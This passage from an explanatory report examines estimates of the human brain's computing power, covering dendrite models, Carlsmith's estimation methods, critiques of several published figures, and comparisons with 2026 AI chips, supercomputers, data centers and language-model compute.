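Part of the difference may be due to size. The simulations place one excitatory and one inhibitory synapse on every micrometer of dendrite, so a cell with longer dendrites has more inputs for the network to handle. The 2026 review *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex* gives an average total dendrite length of 11.6 millimeters for human pyramidal cells in layers 2 and 3, compared with 5.5 millimeters for rodents. The simple estimates of the brain's computing power already count synapses, so they include some of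 this extra complexity.

In the press release *The Secret of Human Intelligence* on AlphaGalileo, the Hebrew University went beyond the preprint by claiming that human neurons are more complex than those of "other mammals" and can perform tasks such as distinguishing images of cats from dogs. The preprint compared humans only with rats, and the simulated cells received random spikes, not images.

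The index doesn't translate directly into computing power either. The three-layer networks fitted all 24 cells with an AUC above 0.99, about as well as the seven-layer network had fitted the original rat cell. But each takes up 59 megabytes, which is about 15 million weights at four bytes per weight, compared with about 10 million in the seven-layer network.

### Smaller models of the same cell

Beniaguev and colleagues called the size of their network an upper bound because they had tried only two types of network, and a better type might be much smaller. They released their data so that others could look for one.

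*The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) describes a far smaller model, the ELM neuron. It keeps about 20 memory values that fade at different rates, as voltages and ion concentrations do in a real cell. Every millisecond, a small network with one hidden layer uses the recent inputs and the current memory values to calculate how to update the memory. A weighted sum of the memory values then gives the probability of a spike. A version called the Branch-ELM first adds up inputs that are close together on a dendrite.

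| Model of the rat cell | Adjustable parameters | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Simple point neuron | 1,280 | 0.912 |
| Smallest accurate Branch-ELM | 5,329 | 0.9915 |
| Standard Branch-ELM | 8,104 | above 0.991 |
| ELM | about 53,000 | above 0.991 |
| LSTM, a common type of network with memory | about 266,000 | above 0.991 |
| Seven-layer network | about 10 million | 0.991 |

The simple point neuron did much worse than the others, so the dendrites do something it leaves out. But the smallest Branch-ELM, with nearly 2,000 times fewer parameters than the seven-layer network, could reproduce what they do. If each parameter takes two FLOPs per millisecond, this model needs about 10⁷ FLOP/s. That comes to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons, which is only ten times the top of Carlsmith's range.

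The Branch-ELM has an advantage because it uses information about which synapses are neighbors. Its predictions got worse when the researchers scrambled the order of the inputs. This advantage matters less for a model of a whole brain if its builders know where each synapse is.

An even simpler model might be enough if the predictions can be less exact. In 2003, Panayiota Poirazi and colleagues found that a two-layer network explained 94 percent of the variation in the output of a detailed pyramidal cell model, and a one-layer network explained 82 percent. The seven-layer network, by contrast, had to predict individual spikes to the millisecond. Carlsmith guesses that in many parts of the brain, though not all, only the rate of firing matters.

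### What a good prediction shows

Even if only a very large network could predict what a neuron does, that wouldn't show that the neuron can do everything the network can. In Carlsmith's example, forecasters need a supercomputer to predict a hurricane's path, but nobody could use the hurricane to do the supercomputer's other work.

The way neurons learn is another reason for doubt. In the seven-layer network, only the weights in the first layer stand for synapses. Beniaguev and colleagues treat the other six layers as properties of the cell that learning cannot change. An engineer can adjust all seven layers for a new task, so the network can learn things that the neuron probably can't. ELSC's *A deep network worth of computations hiding inside a single neuron*, an article from the researchers' own institute, leaves to future work the question of which of the cell's capabilities the brain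 uses.

However, real neurons could be more complex than these results suggest. The neuroscientist Grace Lindsay told Quanta Magazine that the study only compares one model with another. Nobody can yet record all the inputs and outputs of a real neuron, so the detailed simulation may be missing something.

### What the shape of a dendrite limits

Carlsmith credits Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, with a general argument that dendrites can't add very much computation. Many kinds of dendritic computation amount to adding the inputs to one part of the dendrites and then applying a nonlinear function to the sum. Because dendrites branch like a tree, a neuron can't have more of these parts, or subunits, than it has inputs.

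Take a neuron with 1,000 inputs, and allow one FLOP for each addition and ten for each nonlinear function. A point neuron adds up all the inputs and applies one function:

1,000 + 10 = 1,010 FLOPs

Now divide the inputs among ten subunits with 100 inputs each. Each subunit adds up its inputs and applies a function, and then the soma adds up the ten results and applies a function of its own:

10 × (100 + 10) + 10 + 10 = 1,120 FLOPs

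The neuron can now respond to combinations of inputs that a point neuron would miss, with only 11 percent more computation. Even with 1,000 subunits, one for each input, the total would be about 12,000 FLOPs, or 12 times the point neuron's total.

The argument works if the program processes every input at every time step. But Carlsmith's estimate for synapses counts an operation only when a spike arrives. If each of the 1,000 inputs receives one spike per second, that is 1,000 FLOPs a second. Updating the nonlinear functions of ten subunits every millisecond would take 100,000 FLOPs a second, a hundred times as much. With 100 subunits, it would take a thousand times as much.

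A program would save little work by skipping subunits that have received no spikes. A subunit with 100 inputs would rarely be idle, because it would receive a spike every ten milliseconds on average, and NMDA currents last longer than that.

This is a serious problem for the low end of Carlsmith's range, but less so for the high end. With 10¹¹ neurons, ten subunits per neuron would require 10¹⁶ FLOP/s and 100 would require 10¹⁷, both within the range. Several of the experts he consulted thought a small number of subunits would be enough. One of them, Shaul Druckmann, doubted the tree argument, and spikes that travel back from the soma into the dendrites could complicate it.

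### An experiment that could settle the question

Beniaguev and colleagues proposed teaching a real layer 5 neuron a task that a seven-layer network can do, such as classifying handwritten digits. Carlsmith agrees that it would be very strong evidence that simple models underestimate neurons if a single neuron could learn a task thought to require a very large network. Paul Christiano was very skeptical that a cortical neuron could classify digits.

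The test would be most informative with a task that simple neuron models fail. Spieler and colleagues created a task that might qualify, in which a model receives two spoken digits, encoded as spikes, and must output their sum. A single ELM neuron learned to do this, but a network of 500 simple spiking neurons never performed well. The researchers don't claim that a real neuron could do the same. Their model had 186,000 parameters for this task, and they trained it with a method that brains probably can't use.

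But if the real neuron failed, it might be because the experimenters had not found the right way to teach it. To show that a simple model is good enough, researchers would need to record the spikes arriving at all of a neuron's synapses while an animal behaves normally, and then compare the model's output with the neuron's. Erik De Schutter told Carlsmith that there is no reliable way to do this. Researchers can activate chosen synapses one after another in a slice of tissue, but they can't learn from this which patterns of input the neuron receives in a living brain.

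Even a complete recording wouldn't show how accurate the model has to be. To find that out, experimenters would have to show that the model can do the neuron's job in a working circuit, and in most of the brain they don't yet know what that job is.

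## What do other methods of estimating give?

Counting signals at synapses gives an estimate of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the whole brain, which holds only if the count covers everything that matters. Carlsmith also considered three methods that don't require deciding how many FLOPs one spike is worth. One starts from tasks computers can already do, another from the energy the brain uses, and the third from how much information its cells exchange.

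### Scaling up from the retina

The functional method takes a part of the brain whose job a computer can do, and scales up the computing power that job requires. If the part makes up a thousandth of the brain, a thousand times that power should be enough for the whole. Hans Moravec applied this method to the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, which is one of the circuits neuroscientists understand best.

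The retina sends its output to the brain through about a million ganglion cells, whose axons form the optic nerve. Moravec matched each axon to a small patch of the visual field, in which the retina detects edges and movement. In his work on robot vision, one such detection took a computer about 100 calculations. He allowed ten detections a second, because people can't tell separate images apart if they arrive much faster than that. The retina then needs

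10⁶ cells × 100 calculations × 10 per second = 10⁹ calculations per second

By Moravec's figures, the brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the retina. He rounded this up to 100,000, which gives 10¹⁴ calculations per second for the whole brain.

Barak Pearlmutter, one of Carlsmith's experts, expected the figures for edges and movement to be accurate. But Moravec's sum leaves out other things the retina does, such as anticipating where a moving object will be, signaling when an expected flash doesn't come, adapting to changes in lighting, and suppressing vision while the eyes jump from one point to another.

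Newer models try to reproduce the retina's output. Niru Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained a three-layer neural network to predict how a salamander's ganglion cells respond to natural images. Running it for one second takes about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOPs, mostly in the first layer, which processes the image and can serve many cells at once. The computation per cell therefore depends on how many cells share the network. It is about 2 × 10⁹ FLOP/s with the 5 to 15 cells of a typical experiment, and about 10⁷ with 2,500 cells. Carlsmith used the lower figure, which gives 10¹³ FLOP/s for a million cells, but he admitted that he had no clear way to choose. The higher figure would make the estimate for the whole brain 200 times as large.

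Eleanor Batty and colleagues built a different kind of network to predict the responses of primate cells. It needs about 10⁸ FLOP/s, and Carlsmith assumed that each cell would need its own copy, which gives 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the retina. The estimates based on the two networks are thus 10,000 to 100,000 times higher than Moravec's.

The result for the whole brain also depends on how one compares its size with the retina's:

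| Basis for scaling | Brain relative to retina | Whole brain, from Moravec's 10⁹ | Whole brain, from the network models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass or volume | 4 × 10³ to 10⁵ | 4 × 10¹² to 10¹⁴ | 4 × 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ |
| Number of neurons | 10³ to 10⁴ | 10¹² to 10¹³ | 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ |
| Number of synapses | 10⁵ to 10⁶ | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ |
| Energy use | 4 × 10³ | 4 × 10¹² | 4 × 10¹⁶ to 4 × 10¹⁷ |

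Moravec put the retina's mass at 0.02 grams and Rahul Sarpeshkar put it at 0.4, which accounts for the wide range in the first row. Moravec preferred mass and volume to a count of neurons because the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed. Anders Sandberg preferred to count neurons because he thought the retina and the brain differ too much to compare by volume. Counting synapses gives the highest totals, and is the obvious choice for anyone who thinks synapses do most of the computing. But Carlsmith gives only one figure for the retina's synapses, Sarpeshkar's one billion, and couldn't tell where it came from.

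The retina also differs from the rest of the brain in ways that no scaling factor can correct. It learns less, has fewer connections, and passes signals mostly in one direction, so other brain tissue might do more computing per gram. Moravec argued instead that vision matters so much for survival that evolution has probably packed more computing into the retina than into average brain tissue.

Carlsmith treats the network models as only weak evidence that the brain needs more than 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. One reason is a comparison with EfficientNet-B2, a program that identifies the main object in a picture. At ten pictures a second, it needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, half as much as the salamander network, although its pictures are in color and have about 20 times as many pixels. It also has to detect edges and do much that the retina doesn't. So predicting a cell's exact responses may take far more computing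 than performing its function.

### Scaling up from the visual cortex

The same program can serve as a stand-in for part of the visual cortex, the region of the cortex that processes what the eyes see. EfficientNet-B2 includes the right label among its five best guesses for about 95 percent of the pictures in a standard test, roughly as well as a person. To scale up, Carlsmith had to guess what share of the visual cortex does this job, and how much larger the program would have to be to cope with unfamiliar pictures as well as people do. His middle guesses were 1 percent of the visual cortex, or 0.01 to 0.1 percent of the brain's neurons, and a program 100 times as large:

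10¹⁰ × 100 ÷ (0.0001 to 0.001) = 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s

Other guesses ranged from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷. To get the top figure, he multiplied the program's size by 1,000, a number he says he more or less made up.

The main weakness is that the visual cortex does much more than classify images. In mice, their own movements also affect activity there. When Santiago Cadena and colleagues recorded 307 neurons in the primary visual cortex of monkeys, the image shown explained more than 15 percent of the variation in firing for only about half of them. Carlsmith compares the problem to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow replaces, and even "at least a millionth" might not be a sensible answer.

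Other writers have estimated the brain's computing power from programs that handle hearing and language. Eric Drexler assumed that a speech recognition program running on 10⁹ FLOP/s does the work of at least 0.1 percent of the brain, which gives 10¹² FLOP/s or less for the whole. From a translation program he got 10¹³ FLOP/s. Kurzweil's 2005 book includes an estimate of 10¹⁴ calculations per second, based on a program that works out where sounds come from. This is a hundredth of the 10¹⁶ in his forecast.

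A rough comparison like this can also cast doubt on a very high estimate. The physicist Lawrence Krauss claimed that a computer matching the human mind would use more than 10 terawatts. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the Brain and AI*, calculated that this much power would run 4 × 10²⁰ operations a second on average computers, or about 10²² on efficient graphics processors. If the brain needed 10²² operations a second, a processor doing 10¹¹ would equal one hundred-billionth of a brain. Graphics processors could already transcribe speech fairly well in 2015, and Sandberg found it hard to believe that this takes such a tiny part of the brain.

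### What the brain's energy allows

The limit method asks how much computing the brain could do with its energy if it wasted none. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information has a minimum energy cost. To erase a bit, a computer sets it to 0 whether it held a 0 or a 1, so two possible states become one. This lowers the computer's entropy, which depends on how many states it could be in. By the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy can't fall, so the computer must raise the entropy of its surroundings by giving off heat. For each bit, the heat is at least

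E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, T is the temperature in kelvins, and ln 2 is about 0.693. At body temperature, 310 kelvins, this comes to

1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules

The brain uses 20 watts, or 20 joules a second. Dividing that by the minimum energy needed to erase one bit gives a maximum of about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. Perhaps 40 percent of the brain's energy goes to upkeep rather than signaling, and subtracting it would lower the maximum to about 4 × 10²¹.

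Sandberg started from the same 20 watts but published a limit of 1.6 × 10²², more than twice as high. His essay states Landauer's formula correctly, but he divided by 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, which is too small. He probably used the base-10 logarithm of 2, about 0.301, instead of the natural logarithm, because the formula then gives that number. With the natural logarithm, his limit also becomes 7 × 10²¹.

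Converting bit erasures to FLOPs would be easy if the brain did ordinary arithmetic. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers to get an 8-bit result turns 16 bits into 8, so each operation erases at least 8 bits, and the limit would be about 10²¹ FLOP/s. The most efficient digital multipliers in one survey erase about 500 bits per multiplication, which would lower the limit to 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

But nobody knows whether the brain's operations resemble arithmetic. To get a limit in FLOP/s, Carlsmith has to assume that every basic, useful operation in the brain erases at least one bit, and that a computer can reproduce such an operation with a single FLOP. If both are true, 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain.

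Physics doesn't guarantee either of them. A computation erases nothing if someone could work back from its output to its input. For example, a program that splits a number into its two prime factors need not erase anything, because multiplying the factors gives the number back. Yet finding them can take a huge number of FLOPs. In principle a computer can do any calculation reversibly by keeping enough intermediate results, which takes modestly more time and memory. A brain that worked this way could do far more useful work on 20 watts than the limit suggests.

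Several of the experts Carlsmith consulted thought it very unlikely that the brain computes reversibly. Reversible computing requires hardware that loses almost no energy, and engineers are far from building it. The brain is warm and noisy, its parts are large, and it depends on the diffusion of chemicals, which is irreversible. One spike uses 2.4 billion molecules of ATP, each of which releases roughly 25 kT of energy, for a total of nearly 90 billion times the minimum needed to erase one bit. Michael Frank, who works on reversible computing, still thought it possible that some processes in the brain are close to reversible.

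Carlsmith finds these arguments about waste more persuasive than Landauer's principle, and they put the upper limit lower. The brain uses at most about 2 × 10²⁰ molecules of ATP a second. If it needs at least one molecule to do the work of a FLOP, about 10²⁰ FLOP/s is enough to match it. Paul Christiano was very confident that it needs at least ten, which would lower the limit to 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

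The brain may erase far fewer bits than its energy allows. Michael Monteforte and Fred Wolf found that networks of a simple model neuron lose roughly one bit of information per spike. From this Sandberg estimated a loss of 10¹¹ bits a second for the whole brain. Erasing bits at that rate would take less than a billionth of a watt at Landauer's minimum.

An older calculation was based on the energy the brain actually uses rather than the physical minimum. In most long axons, a spike jumps between gaps in the insulation. Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist, estimated in 1989 that each jump uses 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules, so 10 watts can power 2 × 10¹⁵ jumps a second. He assumed that the number of jumps about equals the number of operations at synapses, and concluded that the brain does 10¹³ to 10¹⁶ operations a second.

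### How much information moves

The communication method estimates how much computing the brain does from how much information moves through it. It assumes that the brain, like a well-designed computer, has a sensible balance between communication and computation.

The research group AI Impacts estimated the brain's communication in traversed edges per second (TEPS), a unit engineers use to measure how quickly a supercomputer can search a large network by following its links. AI Impacts treated neurons as the points of the network and synapses as the links, and counted one traversal each time a spike crosses a synapse. This gave 2 × 10¹³ to 6 × 10¹⁴ TEPS for the brain. Eight leading supercomputers had about 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each TEPS. At that ratio, the estimate for the brain is equivalent to 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

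There is little reason to expect the brain to have the same ratio as a supercomputer. Evolution worked under different constraints from engineers, and the ratio in computers has changed over time.

Christiano compared the brain with a single chip, the V100 graphics processor. He estimated that the brain moves about 10¹¹ bytes a second between nearby neurons and 10⁹ over long distances. The V100 moves 10¹² bytes a second to and from its memory and 3 × 10¹¹ to and from other chips. Since the chip moves more data in both cases, one might guess that the brain also computes no faster than the chip, which performs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

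Comparing memory instead gives a very different answer. Storing the brain's synaptic weights at one byte each would take 3,000 to 30,000 V100s, which together perform 3 × 10¹⁷ to 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Carlsmith didn't check these figures, which come from Christiano, and gives this method little weight.

### More recent estimates

A much higher figure comes from Ma and Guo (2025), in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, who put the brain at 6.24 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. In their model, small groups of neurons store information as repeating patterns of spikes. They calculated that the brain could hold about 7.5 × 10¹⁸ bytes this way. Then they assumed that it works through its entire memory every 50 milliseconds, and that each operation involves three 64-bit numbers:

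(7.5 × 10¹⁸ × 8 bits) ÷ (3 × 64 bits × 0.05 seconds) ≈ 6.24 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s

The storage figure is not believable. Ma and Guo got it by assuming that neurons can distinguish moments 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds apart. This is the Planck time, which they describe as the physical limit. Spikes, by contrast, last about a thousandth of a second. The result also depends on how the groups connect. With simpler connections, their model stores only 8.24 × 10¹⁵ bytes, and the same formula then gives about 7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

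They also multiplied the number of neurons by 1,000 to 10,000 FLOPs per spike and by 1,000 to 2,000 spikes a second, which gives 8.6 × 10¹⁶ to 1.72 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. But that firing rate is the fastest a neuron can reach. At the average of 0.1 to 1 spikes a second that Carlsmith uses, the total falls to about 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

Ma and Guo support their main figure with Landauer's principle. If each operation erases 128 bits, the brain needs at least 2.37 watts, which is less than the 3 watts they allow for computing and communication. This shows only that the figure is within the limit, which would also be true of any smaller figure.

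Sharma used his estimate of 10¹⁶ FLOP/s only as a rough unit for comparing the computing power of whole civilizations, and warned that it could be too high or too low by a factor of ten or more.

The highest of these estimates comes from *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), an essay by Ari Allyn-Feuer, who works on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, an engineer at OpenAI. They report that Carlsmith's four methods converge on 10¹⁵ to 10²¹ FLOP/s of computation "occurring in the human brain", and argue that the true figure is near the top of that range, at 10²⁰ to 10²¹.

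Carlsmith thought 10¹⁵ was "more likely than not" to be enough for the brain's tasks, and that they were unlikely to need more than 10²¹. Several of his estimates are below 10¹⁵, so it isn't the bottom of a range. Neither number measures computation that occurs in the brain.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give a higher estimate for two reasons. They multiply by about 1,000 for the complexity of neurons, based on the large network that imitated a rat neuron, although the much smaller Branch-ELM can imitate the same cell. They multiply by another 100 because a neuron computes whenever it "decides" whether to fire, which they say could happen 100 times a second. The second reason has some merit for synapses, where Carlsmith counts only spikes, but his figures for neuron firing already allow 100 to 10,000 updates a second.

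Even Allyn-Feuer and Sanders don't claim that a machine must match their figure. They give an 80 percent chance that human-level AI will need between one ten-thousandth and 10,000 times the brain's computing.

### Do the methods confirm each other?

Many of the estimates overlap between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, but much of this agreement is not independent evidence. The TEPS estimate starts from the number of spikes that cross synapses, as the mechanistic method does, and differs mainly in what it multiplies that number by. Sharma's figure has the same basis, so all three would share any error in the usual values for synapse counts or firing rates.

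The functional method draws on different evidence (how much computing a real task takes), unless one scales up by the number of synapses. But its estimates run from 10¹² to 10²⁰, so some were bound to agree with the other methods. The most useful check is the visual cortex estimate, which reaches only 3 × 10¹⁷ even with a program 1,000 times as large. Carlsmith takes this as weak evidence that the mechanistic range isn't much too low. The energy limit is also independent, but it is only an upper limit, and 10¹³ and 10²⁰ both fall below it.

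| Method | Result for the whole brain (FLOP/s) | Key assumption | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | Simple models of synapses and neurons are good enough | Dendrites or learning may need much more |
| Functional: Moravec's retina | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ (his own figure: 10¹⁴) | The retina mainly detects edges and movement | The retina does more, and differs from other brain tissue |
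| Functional: network models of the retina | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ | A computer must predict the cells' responses | The networks may be far larger than the job requires |
| Functional: visual cortex | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ | Classifying images takes a known share of the region | The region does much more, and the share is a guess |
| Limit: Landauer's principle | At most 7 × 10²¹ | Each useful operation erases at least one bit, and one FLOP can replace it | Reversible operations erase nothing |
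| Communication: TEPS | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ | The brain balances communication and computing as supercomputers do | It reuses the count of spikes at synapses |
| Communication: one V100 chip | At most 10¹⁴ | The brain is no better at computing than at moving data | Comparing memory gives over 1,000 times as much |
| Storage model: Ma and Guo | 6.24 × 10¹⁸ | Neurons can distinguish moments a Planck time apart | Nothing suggests that neurons are so precise |
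| Earlier literature: Sharma | 10¹⁶, give or take a factor of ten or more | Events at synapses count as operations | It is a yardstick, not a new measurement |
| Higher reading of Carlsmith: Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | 10²⁰ to 10²¹ | Neurons are 1,000 times as complex as simple models and compute 100 times as often | Much smaller models can imitate the same neuron |

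## Do today's computers already match the brain's computing power?

By most estimates, today's computers match the brain if only arithmetic counts. When Carlsmith published his survey in 2020, the best machines had already passed the range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s estimated for the brain. The V100 graphics processor did about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and cost roughly $10,000, and the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku did about 4 × 10¹⁷ and cost about $1 billion. A single AI chip now exceeds the 10¹⁵ FLOP/s that Carlsmith thinks is probably enough. Storing as much information as a brain may hold is harder and could take hundreds or thousands of these chips.

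### Chips, supercomputers and data centers

A computer's speed depends on how many bits each number has. Lux, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, does 3.17 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s with 64-bit numbers, 2 × 10¹⁹ with 8-bit numbers and 4 × 10¹⁹ with 4-bit numbers, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026).

The TOP500 ranks supercomputers by their speed at 64-bit arithmetic. AI developers have been moving to formats with fewer bits, according to Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI hardware. As far as the group knows, developers now train most of the largest models with 8-bit numbers. Carlsmith guessed that 8-bit precision would also be enough to match the brain, so 8-bit speeds give the fairer comparison.

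| Machine | FLOP/s | Bits per number | Power | Estimated price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Rubin chip | 1.75 × 10¹⁶ | 8 | 2.5 kilowatts | $55,000 |
| Rack of 72 Rubin chips | 1.26 × 10¹⁸ | 8 | 180 kilowatts | $7.8 million |
| El Capitan (US) | 1.81 × 10¹⁸ | 64 | 29.7 megawatts | – |
| LineShine (China) | 2.20 × 10¹⁸ | 64 | 42.2 megawatts | – |
| Colossus 2 (US) | 2.9 × 10²¹ | 8 | 1,246 megawatts | $47 billion |

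The speeds of the chip and the rack come from NVIDIA's specifications. The company plans for 40,000 Rubin chips in a 100-megawatt data center, or 2.5 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the power for other equipment. The bank Morgan Stanley estimated the prices, as Tom's Hardware reported. LineShine and El Capitan rank first and second in the November 2026 TOP500, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026).

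SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, in Memphis, is the largest data center that Epoch AI has found. The group estimates from satellite images, permits and company statements that its chips equal 1,475,000 of NVIDIA's older H100s. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts one H100 at 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and the cost of a data center at $38 billion per gigawatt, which gives the speed and price in the table. The power figure is less certain. Epoch AI's power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time, according to *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, and they describe how much power a site can draw, not how much it uses.

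One Rubin chip is 17 times as fast as Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and six chips exceed the top of his range. Matching the 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders attribute to the brain would take 5,700 to 57,000 chips, and Colossus 2 has the computing power of far more chips than that. Only the limit from Landauer's principle, 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, is beyond any single site today, and one may reach it by 2030. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projected that the leading AI supercomputer of that year would do 2 × 10²² FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts of power.

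### What 1,000 dollars buys

Moravec and Kurzweil measured progress by the computing power that $1,000 would buy. Moravec predicted in 1998 that cheap machines would match the brain in the 2020s, based on his estimate that the brain performs 10¹⁴ calculations per second. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second by about 2020.

Based on the price of a V100 chip, $1,000 bought about 10¹³ FLOP/s in 2020, a thousandth of what Kurzweil had forecast. Based on the estimated price of a Rubin chip, it now buys 3.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers. Google's TPU v6e chip provides more computing power per dollar. Epoch AI puts it at 3.6 × 10¹² bit-operations per second per dollar (the number of operations multiplied by the number of bits in each), or 4.5 × 10¹⁴ 8-bit operations per second for $1,000.

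Moravec's forecast has therefore come true in the decade he named, although this counts a fiftieth of a Rubin chip, which nobody can buy separately. With 16-bit numbers, Rubin falls slightly short of his figure, while the TPU still exceeds it. Today's hardware still falls short of Kurzweil's forecast by a factor of 20 to 30. The average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49 percent more performance each year since 2023, according to Epoch AI (2026). If that continues, $1,000 will buy Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ operations per second by about 2029 and Kurzweil's 10¹⁶ in about 2035, some 15 years later than he predicted.

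Kurzweil's 2005 claim about 2045 would require far more hardware. He estimated that each brain performs 10¹⁶ calculations per second, which gives about 6.5 × 10²⁵ for the 6.5 billion people alive in 2005. His claim for 2045 is a billion times that, or 6.5 × 10³⁴. The largest known AI data centers together equal 15.8 million H100s, according to ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026), or about 3 × 10²² FLOP/s. To reach Kurzweil's total by 2045, that capacity would have to double every five and a half months for 19 years. According to Epoch AI, the record capacity for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, a much shorter period.

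Energy is a harder obstacle. If each calculation erased just one bit, 6.5 × 10³⁴ calculations per second would need at least about 200 terawatts under Landauer's limit, roughly ten times the power humanity uses. Only reversible computing could avoid this limit.

### Storing and moving the data

The brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synaptic weights would fill 100 to 1,000 terabytes at one byte each. A Rubin chip has 0.288 terabytes of fast memory, so storing the weights alone would take about 350 to 3,500 chips. These would fill 5 to 49 racks and cost roughly $40 million to $380 million. The chips would do at least 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, 60 times the top of Carlsmith's range, so most of their arithmetic capacity would go unused. Each rack also has up to 54 terabytes of slower memory, which could hold weights that a program seldom uses and reduce the number of racks.

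The processors also have to read the weights from memory. A Rubin chip reads 19.2 terabytes per second, so it can go through its whole memory about 67 times a second. That would be more than enough for a program that reads a weight only when a spike arrives at that synapse, which happens once a second or less. A program that updated every synapse every millisecond would need 1,000 passes a second, so on the same chips it would run about 15 times slower than real time.

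To reach its advertised speed, the chip must do about 900 operations on every byte it reads from memory. Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 FLOPs for each spike at a synapse. If the program reads one byte per spike, the chip would reach only 0.1 to 11 percent of that speed, and probably less, since the weights it needs would be scattered across its memory. Supercomputers show a similar drop. The TOP500 ranks them by Linpack, a test that does a lot of arithmetic on each number fetched from memory. LineShine is the fastest machine in the world on HPCG, a test that depends more on memory, but its 2.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s there is only 1 percent of its Linpack score, according to figures in Qazinform's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine tops latest TOP500 global ranking* (2026).

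Communication between chips is even slower. A Rubin chip exchanges up to 3 terabytes per second with others in its rack, but only 0.45 with the network outside. Both figures exceed Christiano's estimate of the traffic between the brain's nearby neurons. Delay is more likely to be the problem, because spikes are tiny messages to many destinations, and computer networks work best with large blocks of data. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone pointed out to Carlsmith that the brain has less of this problem because it stores long-term memories where it computes.

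### Energy

Colossus 2 can draw as much power as 62 million brains at 20 watts each. This says little about efficiency, since it also does vastly more arithmetic than one brain is thought to need. A better comparison is how much computing each can do with 20 watts. For a Rubin chip, the answer is

1.75 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s × 20 watts ÷ 2,500 watts = 1.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s

If the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, it is about 7 times as efficient as the chip. At 10¹⁷ it is 700 times as efficient, and at 10¹³ the chip is 14 times as efficient as the brain. Whether brains compute far more efficiently than machines, as is commonly believed, therefore depends on which estimate is right.

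The brain has a much clearer advantage in memory. Holding its synaptic weights would take 350 to 3,500 chips, which would use about 0.9 to 9 megawatts, at least 40,000 times as much power as a brain. A Rubin chip has about 60,000 FLOP/s for each byte of fast memory, while a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would have 1 to 10 FLOP/s per byte.

Much of the recent gain in efficiency comes from using less precise numbers. Sandberg noted in 2016 that NVIDIA's Titan X did 6.2 × 10¹² FLOP/s on 250 watts. Rubin does about 280 times as many operations per watt with 8-bit numbers, but only about twice as many with 32-bit numbers, the format used for the Titan X figure. The comparison understates Rubin's efficiency a little, because its 2,500 watts include its share of the data center's power.

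The energy a task takes also depends on the method. Sandberg's example is sorting a list of a thousand items, which takes a person about an hour and a computer microseconds. A brain uses 72,000 joules in an hour, and a Rubin chip uses 0.0025 joules in a microsecond. Sandberg argued that neurons could probably sort quickly too if they were wired for it, but that people sort in slow, deliberate steps that each involve huge numbers of neurons.

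### Running a model and training it

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it uses some or all of its adjustable weights, called parameters. Epoch AI's *Estimation* puts the work at about two FLOPs per active connection. Companies seldom publish the size of their best models, but suppose that one uses 10¹¹ parameters for each token and writes 50 tokens a second, several times faster than people talk:

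10¹¹ parameters × 2 FLOPs × 50 tokens per second = 10¹³ FLOP/s

This is the bottom of Carlsmith's range and a hundredth of his 10¹⁵ figure. It excludes the computation needed to refer back to earlier text, which grows as a conversation gets longer.

One Rubin chip can do enough arithmetic for 1,750 such conversations. But if it handled just one, it would still have to read all 10¹¹ parameters from memory for every token. At one byte per parameter, that would mean reading 5 terabytes per second, a quarter of what its memory can deliver, but the chip would use less than 0.1 percent of its arithmetic capacity. Companies therefore process many users' requests together, so that the chip reads each parameter once and applies it to all of them.

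In training, each token costs about three times as much as it does in use, because of the backward pass. NVIDIA uses 100 trillion tokens of training text in one of its own examples. With that amount, training would take

10¹¹ parameters × 6 FLOPs × 10¹⁴ tokens = 6 × 10²⁵ FLOPs

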